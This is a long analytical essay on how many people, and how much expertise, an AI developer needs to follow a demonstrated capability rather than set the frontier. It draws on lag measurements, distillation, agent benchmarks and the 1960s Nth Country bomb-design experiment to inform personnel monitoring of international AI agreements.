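# Following versus Leading in AI: How Many People, and How Expert, Each Takes

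## What following and frontier setting mean, and which people are counted

In AI development, following means reaching a capability after another developer has demonstrated it. Frontier setting means reaching a capability that, so far as outsiders know, nobody has reached before. Followers have often caught up within months, sometimes with a fraction of the leader's computing power. It is harder to tell whether they also need far fewer and less expert people, because companies publish test scores much more readily than staff lists.

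How many people an AI program needs, and how expert they must be, matters to anyone who would have to monitor an international agreement on AI. Suppose several states agree to limit the capability of the models they train, and one secretly trains models beyond the limit. Its covert program would need chips, electricity and staff. Personnel monitoring means looking for such a program through its staff. Inspectors interview engineers, track where known experts work, and give whistleblowers a safe way to report. If the program needs fewer people, inspectors have fewer to notice and question, and there are fewer who might decide to talk.

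How many people a violator needs depends partly on what the agreement forbids. A capability ceiling forbids models above a set level. If some developer has already exceeded that level, a violator can break the rule by following. A halt at the frontier forbids going beyond the strongest capability already shown, so a violator has to do something nobody has done. Evidence about the size of following teams therefore applies directly to a ceiling set below the frontier, but probably gives only a lower bound for a halt at the frontier.

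### Where following ends and frontier setting begins

Following and frontier setting describe a developer's position on one capability at one time. A laboratory sets the frontier when it reaches a result that, so far as outsiders know, no one has reached before. This includes a result that a rival has reached but kept secret, because the laboratory had to work without knowing that it was possible. Following covers every route to a capability that someone has already shown. A follower may reconstruct the method from papers and rumours. It may start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, or it may train its own model on the outputs of the stronger one, which is called distillation. These routes require very different amounts of work.

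A laboratory can lead and follow at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, asks how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete. They can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or exploit the leaders' models, and only invention gives them a chance of overtaking. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed OpenAI in building a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also devised new methods, including a way to cut the memory that a model needs for long texts (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power (GRPO). Because leaders can copy such methods in turn, Epoch AI doubts that copying favours followers by much.

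### How a developer makes a large model

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it continues a piece of text. Developers set these numbers in two main stages.

The first stage is pretraining. The model receives trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. After every batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made the predictions better. A common rule of thumb gives the cost:

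C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes about two operations to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the rule implies about 15 trillion tokens of text.

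Pretraining produces a model that knows a great deal but follows instructions poorly. Post-training makes it useful. Developers first show the model examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a software repair, and an automatic checker or another model scores the attempt. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff have to build a large collection of these practice tasks, each with its own tools and scoring. Epoch AI expects that followers will still have to build much of this themselves, because distillation alone rarely produces good reasoning across many kinds of task.

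The final training run is the single large computation that produces the released model. Before it, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which data, settings and methods work, and most of the leading companies' computing budget goes to these experiments. More surprisingly, Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that mostly trail the frontier, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Evidently they still have to search for ways to build a capability they know exists, although some of their experiments may aim at new methods rather than at catching up.

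The usual list of inputs to AI development is compute, data, algorithms and people. The first three also depend on people. Engineers keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, other staff collect and clean data or write the tasks models practice on, and researchers decide which algorithms to test.

### Four measures of personnel

"Following takes fewer people" can mean at least four things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

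The narrowest count includes only the core team, the researchers and engineers who design the model, run the experiments and manage the final training run. Commentators usually mean these people when they say a small group built a famous model.

Total staff is a wider measure that also counts the engineers who maintain the software and chips, the people who label data or write practice tasks, and the workers who run the data centre, including its cooling and power supply. Which workers to include is a matter of judgement. If a company rents its computing power, the data-centre technicians work for someone else, but an inspector could still question them.

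The level of expertise is what the staff must be able to do, as distinct from how many of them there are. A project might need several people who have trained a very large model before, or it might manage with good software engineers and a clear written account of how to do it. Pay is an imperfect measure of expertise, because salaries also depend on how much money employers have and how hard they compete for the same recruits. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power, but that is weak evidence that DeepSeek's work takes less skill.

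Finally, there is the number of people in the world who could do the work, whether or not they are doing it now. Any estimate of this number depends on how much expertise one requires.

The measures can move in opposite directions. If a published method lets ordinary engineers do what only a few specialists could do before, the core team may shrink while the world's pool of capable people grows. Both changes make a monitor's work harder, because a small team has few potential whistleblowers and a large pool has more experts than anyone can track.

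Following can also lower one measure without lowering another. In an invented example, a leader employs 200 researchers to find a new training method, then runs the final training for three months in a data centre with 150 technicians. A follower reads a full account of the method and needs only 30 researchers. If it trains a model of the same size, on similar chips and in the same time, it still needs about 150 technicians. The core team shrinks by 85 per cent, but the total falls by only about half, from 350 to 180. Epoch AI similarly points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still have to carry out its own training run, which might take three months.

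### How far followers trail the leaders

Outsiders have measured the progress of open-weight model developers, many of them Chinese, better than that of any other followers. In measurements from 2026, their models were roughly three to eight months behind the strongest publicly available closed models, with much of that range due to the choice of test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a single score for general capability that the testing firm Artificial Analysis estimates from many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.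 These lags depend on the date chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

On its own Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from resampled test results. The four-month figure is somewhat generous to open models because it treats one as level with an earlier closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. A rough calculation gives a result closer to the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the leading score has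 risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap is equivalent to about seven months of progress.

The United States government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concerns an open-weight model that Z.ai, the company formerly named Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. Overall it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI's method treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

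p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The evaluators then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. They report ability on a scale where every 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. According to the American think tank CFR, results on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a lag of only two months, though the company conceded three to six months in the same report. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that developers cannot practise on. On a well-known public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another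 programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, which makes its figure more credible. CAISI is an American agency grading a Chinese rival, but Epoch AI, which has no such role, found an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen.

A general index can also hide large differences between skills. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind when it came out. But in a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did much worse than the leading models at attacking computer systems. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control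 of the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cyber lag for open-weight models generally at six to seven months in October. They also described a trial of 11 tasks from Epoch AI's office work, in which open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

All of these lags are measured from public release dates. Leading companies keep some of their strongest models private, so followers may be further behind the best existing model than any index can show. Not all followers publish their weights. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, when the leaders were at 169. Mantell and Stewart called it Google's closest approach to the frontier since February.

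The lag doesn't measure how much work the follower did, which is its largest omission for the question of personnel. A follower that is 93 days behind may have worked on its model for much longer, because Moonshot and its rivals keep permanent research staffs who begin on the next model long before a competitor shows what it can do. Part of the delay may also come from a shortage of chips. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A company could therefore be three months behind with a larger staff than the leader, or a year behind with a tenth of the leader's staff.

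## How knowing that a capability exists shortens the search for it

Unlike the leader, a follower starts out knowing that somebody has already achieved the capability. This knowledge, without any account of the method, is an existence proof.

In the early 1950s, before there was an AI industry, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that knowing a problem can be solved makes it much easier to solve. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared research to codebreaking. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that the message isn't gibberish, because opponents sometimes mix in meaningless strings of characters. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. Wiener applied this argument to the atomic bomb. He thought the one secret the United States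 might have kept was that a bomb could be built, and that it had given this secret away freely. Once scientists elsewhere knew, he expected them to need "merely a few years".

Some people on the bomb project had expected this. According to an account in the University of Chicago Magazine, one proposal in private discussions near the end of the war in Europe was not to drop the bomb, in the hope of keeping the secret.

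Wiener's fifty per cent was a guess, and it is hard to test against the history of the bomb. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but its scientists also had design information from spies. The historian Steven Shapin qualifies the argument by saying Hiroshima showed that other countries could make a bomb if they knew what the Americans knew and committed the same resources.

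Heads of AI companies have made similar claims, usually about their competitors. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* quotes a December 2024 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that seems to have been aimed at DeepSeek. "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works," he wrote, but extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. Dataconomy quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it. Both men run companies that want credit for inventing things, and neither gave any data.

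Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had less reason to flatter inventors in May 2023, when his company was just starting out as a follower. He told Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that a company content with replication could train a model in a few tries, at very low cost. Research costs more, he said, because it takes many experiments and comparisons, and so more computing power and more capable staff. His remark bears most directly on personnel, but the replicator he describes has more to go on than knowing that the capability exists. It also has public papers and open-source code, which are hints, meaning public information that narrows the list of methods a follower must try. A year later, in *Uncovering DeepSeek*, he was more cautious about the cost, telling Yu, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost."

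### A worked example

This invented example separates the work saved by an existence proof from the work saved by a hint. Suppose that n equally promising methods might produce some capability, and that testing each one takes c person-months (one person's work for one month). With probability q, exactly one of the methods works; otherwise, none does. A developer who finds the working method then spends F person-months building the full system.

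If one method works, a developer who tests them in random order finds it after (n + 1)/2 tests on average. If none works, the developer tests all n and has nothing to show for it. For each project that succeeds there are on average (1 − q)/q projects that fail, so the expected work per success, counting the failures, is

F + c(n + 1)/2 + ((1 − q)/q) × c × n

Now take 40 methods, six person-months per test, an even chance that any method works, and 60 person-months to build the system.

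| What the developer knows | Building the system | Finding the method | Failed projects | Total person-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 60 | 123 | 240 | 423 |
| That the capability exists | 60 | 123 | 0 | 183 |
| That it exists, plus a hint that leaves four methods | 60 | 15 | 0 | 75 |

Knowing that the capability exists removes 57 per cent of the expected work in this example. That is close to Wiener's figure of half, but only because of the numbers chosen. The saving depends heavily on how doubtful experts were beforehand. Learning that some method works would save only 13 per cent if they had been 90 per cent sure of it, but 92 per cent if they had given it a 10 per cent chance.

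All of this saving comes from avoiding failed projects. A leader whose project succeeds spends 183 person-months on average, the same as a follower who knows only that the capability exists. Comparing their teams would therefore miss the saving unless the comparison also included the leader's abandoned projects and rivals' failed attempts. If the follower's team is much smaller, hints, better tools or cheaper computing are likelier reasons than the existence proof. For a government considering a covert program, an existence proof mainly removes the risk of spending years on something impossible.

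Knowing that a capability exists also makes it easier to keep searching. After 20 failed tests in the example, a developer without the proof should put the chance that one of the remaining methods works at one in three, and might sensibly stop. A developer with the proof knows that one of the 20 remaining methods works. Leaders have to continue on conviction alone. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the path to it was never clear and that much of several years' research did not work out. OpenAI's leadership kept paying for the work despite the early setbacks because it believed that something in that direction had to succeed. Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman said that he had been less sure at the beginning.

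Neither an existence proof nor a hint reduces F, the work of building the system once the method is clear. If building takes 600 person-months instead of 60, the three totals become 963, 723 and 615, and the proof and hint together save 36 per cent of the work instead of 82 per cent. Hassabis's factor of 100 could hold in this example only if building took at most 1 per cent of the inventor's total effort. That seems unlikely for a large language model, since every developer has to prepare data, build practice tasks and keep a long training run going.

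A total in person-months also doesn't fix the size of the team. The follower with the hint could use six people for about a year or three people for about two. Finishing sooner can take more total work, however. Suppose that each test occupies one person for six months. A team of 40 could test all 40 methods at once and finish in six months, using 240 person-months. One person testing the methods in turn would stop at the first success, so the work would take only 123 person-months on average, but that is about ten years. With four methods left, the same person would need 15 months on average. A covert program that can wait can therefore use a smaller team than a company racing its rivals to the same result.

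In real searches, developers rarely have a complete list of methods, and a capability may need several new ideas at once. A team may also test the right method badly and throw it out.

### Attention and money

In the example, somebody has already decided to search. Many organisations that could search never start, and seeing another succeed can change their minds. Yu reports an AI researcher's view that managers would normally reject a proposal to redesign the attention mechanism, a central part of language models, because most people lack the confidence to try. DeepSeek did try, and Liang said a team spent months making one young researcher's idea work.

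The years after GPT-3 show how much such decisions matter. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model, in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on most of the tasks where the two can be compared. Google, which then ran a separate language-model effort, took an estimated eighteen months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model, even though it had the money, chips and staff from the beginning. A former Google engineer who had worked on language models said that such laboratories clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

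DeepMind had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3 came out, and according to Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, GPT-3's release added an organisational push. The comparison isn't perfect, because PaLM was a much larger and better model than GPT-3 and some of the extra time presumably went into that. Still, the gap between two well-funded laboratories under the same parent company is hard to explain by a lack of resources.

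Meta's deliberate replication of GPT-3 is a similar case. Meta published the model, OPT-175B, in May 2022, about two years after the original. The project took an estimated 78 days, so most of the two years passed before it began. Starting later made the work easier, because chips had become more efficient and other developers had published software for training very large models.

Proof that a capability exists may do little to speed up the search for it if few people notice. Liang told Yu that GPT-3 had convinced him that progress would need a great deal of computing power. In 2021 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, invested in a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, and he said most people still couldn't understand why. GPT-3 had already shown that the technology worked, but even High-Flyer didn't start hiring for its language-model company until the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had become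 popular and made this clear to many more people.

This effect works against the saving in the worked example. Each follower may need to do less work than the leader did, but many more organisations decide to follow, so the total number of people working on the capability can rise sharply.

### The reasoning models that followed o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing a full account of how it had trained the model. By November, DeepSeek had released a preview of its own, R1-Lite, and Alibaba's Qwen team had released QwQ. Both dates come from the reference list of *Virgo* (2025), an attempt to reproduce o1's style of reasoning in a model that handles images. In December, *o1-Coder* (2024), which tried to reproduce o1 for programming, already listed six industrial releases and nine other efforts to analyse or replicate the model.

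Larger companies followed. Wolfe's *Demystifying Reasoning Models* describes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released in December 2024, as a response to o1. DeepSeek released the full R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, its first model with a publicly documented extended thinking mode, according to Guo's *Reasoning model families (catalog)*. Five months after o1-preview, at least four other developers had released reasoning models, though these varied in quality.

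Followers who knew that o1 worked still had to find out how. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes several attempts to produce long chains of reasoning for training. In one, a program built a tree of possible reasoning steps and a model scored each step. In another, several copies of a model debated a problem, and the researchers turned the debate into training text. They could use o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for some of the scoring, so even these early followers had more to work with than the knowledge that o1 worked.

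DeepSeek may also have had more to work with than the knowledge that o1 was possible. Fortune (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model, R1, on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The report doesn't establish that it did, but the possibility makes R1 a doubtful example of what knowledge of success alone can do. R1 seems to have taken much less compute to train than o1, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁵, although Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative. DeepSeek's own efficiency methods could explain part of that difference, as could training on OpenAI's outputs.

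According to unconfirmed hearsay from an unnamed source, OpenAI had the advances behind o1 for some time before releasing it, and its employees wrongly believed that rivals had made similar ones. Rivals had seen press reports about the work but were not sure how important it was or how good the results were, and they made a serious effort only after the release. If this account is right, a product that anyone could test spurred rivals much more than rumours of the capability had, and the release helped them more than OpenAI expected.

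R1 then set off a second wave. It prompted many replication efforts, and Meta reportedly formed special teams to study it, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*. o1 had already shown four months earlier that reasoning models were possible. R1 added a description of the method, downloadable weights and a lot of publicity. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replication studies, cites a collection of two million reasoning traces generated with R1.

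### Is this the four-minute mile?

People in AI often compare such bursts of success to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and five more runners did it within two years, according to the blog sriramk. Epoch AI uses the same comparison for laboratories that see a rival's breakthrough, realise they could do it too, and work hard to copy it.

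The order of events doesn't show that the news caused the later successes. John Landy became the second man to run a mile in under four minutes 46 days after Bannister, but he had come within about two seconds of the mark in 1952, before anyone had shown it was possible. In AI, too, several laboratories may have been close to the same result for reasons other than the news. The blog lists intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and roughly equal access to capital and computing power.

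There is good evidence for the shared ideas. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026) traces a four-year line of work that led to both o1 and R1, and concludes that neither of them invented reasoning. Researchers elsewhere could draw on the same work. Wiener described something similar in his own war work. Three secret military projects each needed the same type of equation, and because none could learn of it from the others, it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. The duplication wasted at least six months and many man-years, but all three projects succeeded without any prior evidence that it could be done.

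A more recent case is the jump in the quality of coding models in late 2025 and early 2026. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had wondered why several developers made this jump at about the same time. He first suggested stronger general reasoning, feedback from users writing code, and enough data. He then added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it with vigor". The first three reasons would apply to any large developer, whether or not a rival had gone first.

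Shared ideas and compute can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about eight months after training it, and almost nobody outside the company knew. No rival released a comparable model in that time, even though the largest rivals had plenty of computing power and had read the same papers. Epoch AI cites another case that similar compute explains poorly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with only limited public information about how it worked.

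The evidence on o1 is mixed. Hearsay about rivals who held back until its release supports the four-minute-mile reading. But DeepSeek released its preview about two months after o1-preview, which suggests that the company already had much of the necessary research, software and staff in place. Both may be true, because a laboratory that has these in place can move very fast once it knows which of its many ideas to devote its chips to.

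DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had experienced research teams before September 2024, so their speed is weak evidence of how many people a newcomer without such a team would need.

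## What papers, code, model weights and outputs save a follower

A newcomer without an experienced research team depends much more on what other developers have made public. This may be only a demonstration of the capability, or it may be a finished model that the newcomer can download. The table lists six kinds of help, from least to most useful, with the work and specialists that a follower can usually do without in each case.

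| What the follower has | Work it can skip | Specialists it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | Projects aimed at something impossible | None, on a project that succeeds |
| A general description of the method | Testing most of the rival methods | Some of the researchers who would run those tests |
| A full paper | Working out the design and most of the settings | Most of the researchers who invent methods |
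| Working code | Writing and debugging the training software | Many of the engineers who make training fast and reliable |
| Outputs from the stronger model | Writing example answers, and part of the reinforcement learning | Subject experts who write solutions, and some post-training researchers |
| The weights (trained parameters) | All of the training | Everyone except the engineers who run the model |

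The order is rough. A company can sell access to a model and keep its methods secret, so a follower may have outputs but no paper and no code. That follower still needs engineers who can write training software.

Rivals can learn more from a publicly available model than that a capability exists. Epoch AI thinks it plausible, based on how fast OpenAI's "mini" models run, that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. A rival that reaches the same conclusion learns that a much smaller model can perform nearly as well as a large one, which hints at where to direct its research.

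A general description mostly saves researchers' time, because it shortens the search, as the hint did in the worked example above. A full paper adds settings and experimental results, so staff can check whether their own version behaves correctly. They still have to turn the text into working software, and AI agents, at least, often fail at this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes PRBench, a 2026 test in which no agent reproduced a physics paper from start to finish. Working code removes the need to write the software from the text, although code tuned for one company's chips may run badly on another's.

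### A bomb design from public sources

The Nth Country Experiment tested how far a small team could get on published information. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the United States, asked two young physicists to design one from unclassified sources. A third joined them later. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the job would be for the next country that tried.

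*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three man-years over two and a half years. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started part-time, and Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965. In the final year only Selden and Dobson worked on the design, Dobson half-time. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964. None had worked on weapons, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes them as typical of the physicists the laboratory hired. The result doesn't seem to have required exceptional talent, though a weapons laboratory could presumably choose among good candidates.

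The team submitted its final design in December 1966. Laboratory staff gave it a hypothetical test the following April, and nobody built it. Dobson and colleagues report that the experiment succeeded, so the laboratory evidently considered the design credible, but the government has removed most of the details from the public versions of both reports. Two laboratory physicists who reviewed the design calculated different values for some of the team's figures and thought the team was too confident in its prediction of the explosion's size.

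The three man-years produced only a design. Under the rules, the physicists assumed that any material could be made in any shape, and the experiment left out engineering and fabrication. It also left out the production of nuclear material, which Frank counts as one of the two major technical problems for a country that wants a small stockpile. Laboratory staff helped with the design by standing in for the support groups that a real country would have, supplying calculations and experimental results on request. They answered in writing, relied only on open information and tried to volunteer nothing. Three is therefore the size of the core team, and a real weapons program would need far more people.

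The three man-year figure is uncertain even as a measure of the design work. Almost half of that time went into the final report and other documentation, although the physicists found that writing also clarified their ideas. They chose a harder type of design partly because it appealed to them, and thought they could have finished a simpler one much sooner. However, working inside a weapons laboratory may have helped them. To guard against leaks, the laboratory kept them apart from its weapons designers, and they wrote down any chance remark from a colleague that might have helped.

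The physicists named two advantages they had over the wartime designers at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had a large technical literature that had appeared since 1945. Because they had both from the start, the experiment can't show how much each one saved. Neither spared them the work of coming up with the right questions, which the team later thought had been a major part of the problem. They also misjudged how long the work would take. In the autumn of 1965 they expected to finish the necessary calculations in "a month or two", but they took about another year to submit the design.

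### How much hints help AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the value of different hints, with AI agents as the followers. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to find the fastest way to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to less than three. They published the code for each record, so anyone can see what changed from one to the next.

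The researchers turned this history into 19 tasks. In each one, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Some agents got no hint. Others got pseudocode (an outline of the program in half-formal language), a description in ordinary prose, a short paper about the improvement, or a combination of these. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

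share recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old is the training time of the record the agent started from, t_new is the time of the next human record, and t_agent is the agent's time. If contestants cut the record from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reached 190, the agent would score 50 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each with five programs for organising its attempts, and repeated every combination three times. That came to 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent of the improvement on average. The next table shows the range of results with hints across the five programs.

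| Model | Pseudocode | Prose description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

OpenAI's o3-mini benefited most from the hint closest to working code, which fits the order given above. The other models fit it less well. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. A follower needs enough engineering skill to benefit from a hint, and a better hint can't fully make up for a lack of that skill.

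The researchers also ran a harder version of the test, in which the agent, using o3-mini and all three hints, had to build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the human record. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 per cent of the second when it could start from the contestants' code. Much of its earlier success therefore came from starting each step with somebody else's working program. A follower that must reconstruct a long series of improvements from descriptions would face the same build-up of errors, although human engineers might catch more of them.

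Every agent started from a fast, working program, so even those without hints had far more help than just knowing that the result was possible. The records may also have been in some models' training data, which would make the scores too high.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark with their successors. Related tests from 2026 suggest that newer agents need much less help. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, used a version of the speedrun in which contestants try to train the model in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. Two agents that could read the public records worked for about two weeks and made about 10,000 trial runs. The better one, which used Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. In another round, where every idea had to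 be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were good at combining and tuning known methods but needed a supply of human ideas to keep improving.

Three months later the company cut off the agents' internet access. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents received a starting program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The human record was 2,600 steps. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent. These figures are from each model's best run, since the company usually started at least three and continued the most promising one.

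The 82 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 20 per cent of 2025, because the agents had much more time and a different goal. It also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a result is possible. Prime Intellect found that the winning methods all resembled ones in the published literature, much of which was presumably in the models' training data, so the agents could draw on it even without an internet connection.

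Some recent results are weaker. Prime Intellect cites a test by another company, Intology, in which agents without internet access recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. Agents that start from a current record, with no later solution to copy, have made only modest gains. When METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents this way, the best were more cost-effective than human contestants only up to a budget of about $3,000.

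### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation lets a follower use a leader's model without learning how the leader built it. The follower collects questions and the stronger model's answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce the same text. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

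where p is the probability that the follower's model gives to each token of the answer, based on everything before it. This is the same procedure as pretraining, applied to text that someone has chosen for its quality. It also gives the model more to learn from than reinforcement learning, where a long attempt may earn only one score. In distillation every token of the answer provides a correction.

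DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compiled the scores below, which come from a mathematics competition (AIME), a larger collection of mathematics problems (MATH) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
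| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on AIME and GPQA and nearly all of it on MATH. The smallest kept 86 per cent of the MATH score but only about a third of the AIME score. The losses are much larger on the harder tests, so MATH scores alone understate how much performance a much smaller model loses.

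Distillation doesn't need much text. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, compared with the roughly 15 trillion used to pretrain R1's base model. Human experts writing 1,000 tokens an hour would need more than 2,000 person-years to produce that many, so a developer that couldn't distill would instead build practice tasks and run reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore mainly saves the work of post-training researchers and the engineers who support them. It doesn't replace pretraining. Alibaba had already pretrained the Qwen models, so DeepSeek needed only to add R1's way of reasoning. A follower without a suitable open-weight model would still have to pretrain its own.

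It is harder to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Judging by the Qwen scores, Epoch AI found that it reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Broader comparisons point to smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on some other tests, and OpenAI's mini models often struggle with questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

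Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it. If it saved a factor of four, for example, the follower would still face a 2.5-fold gap. Savings could be larger for a follower that wanted only one narrow skill. A covert program might well want this, since its sponsors may care about a particular military or cyber capability rather than general performance.

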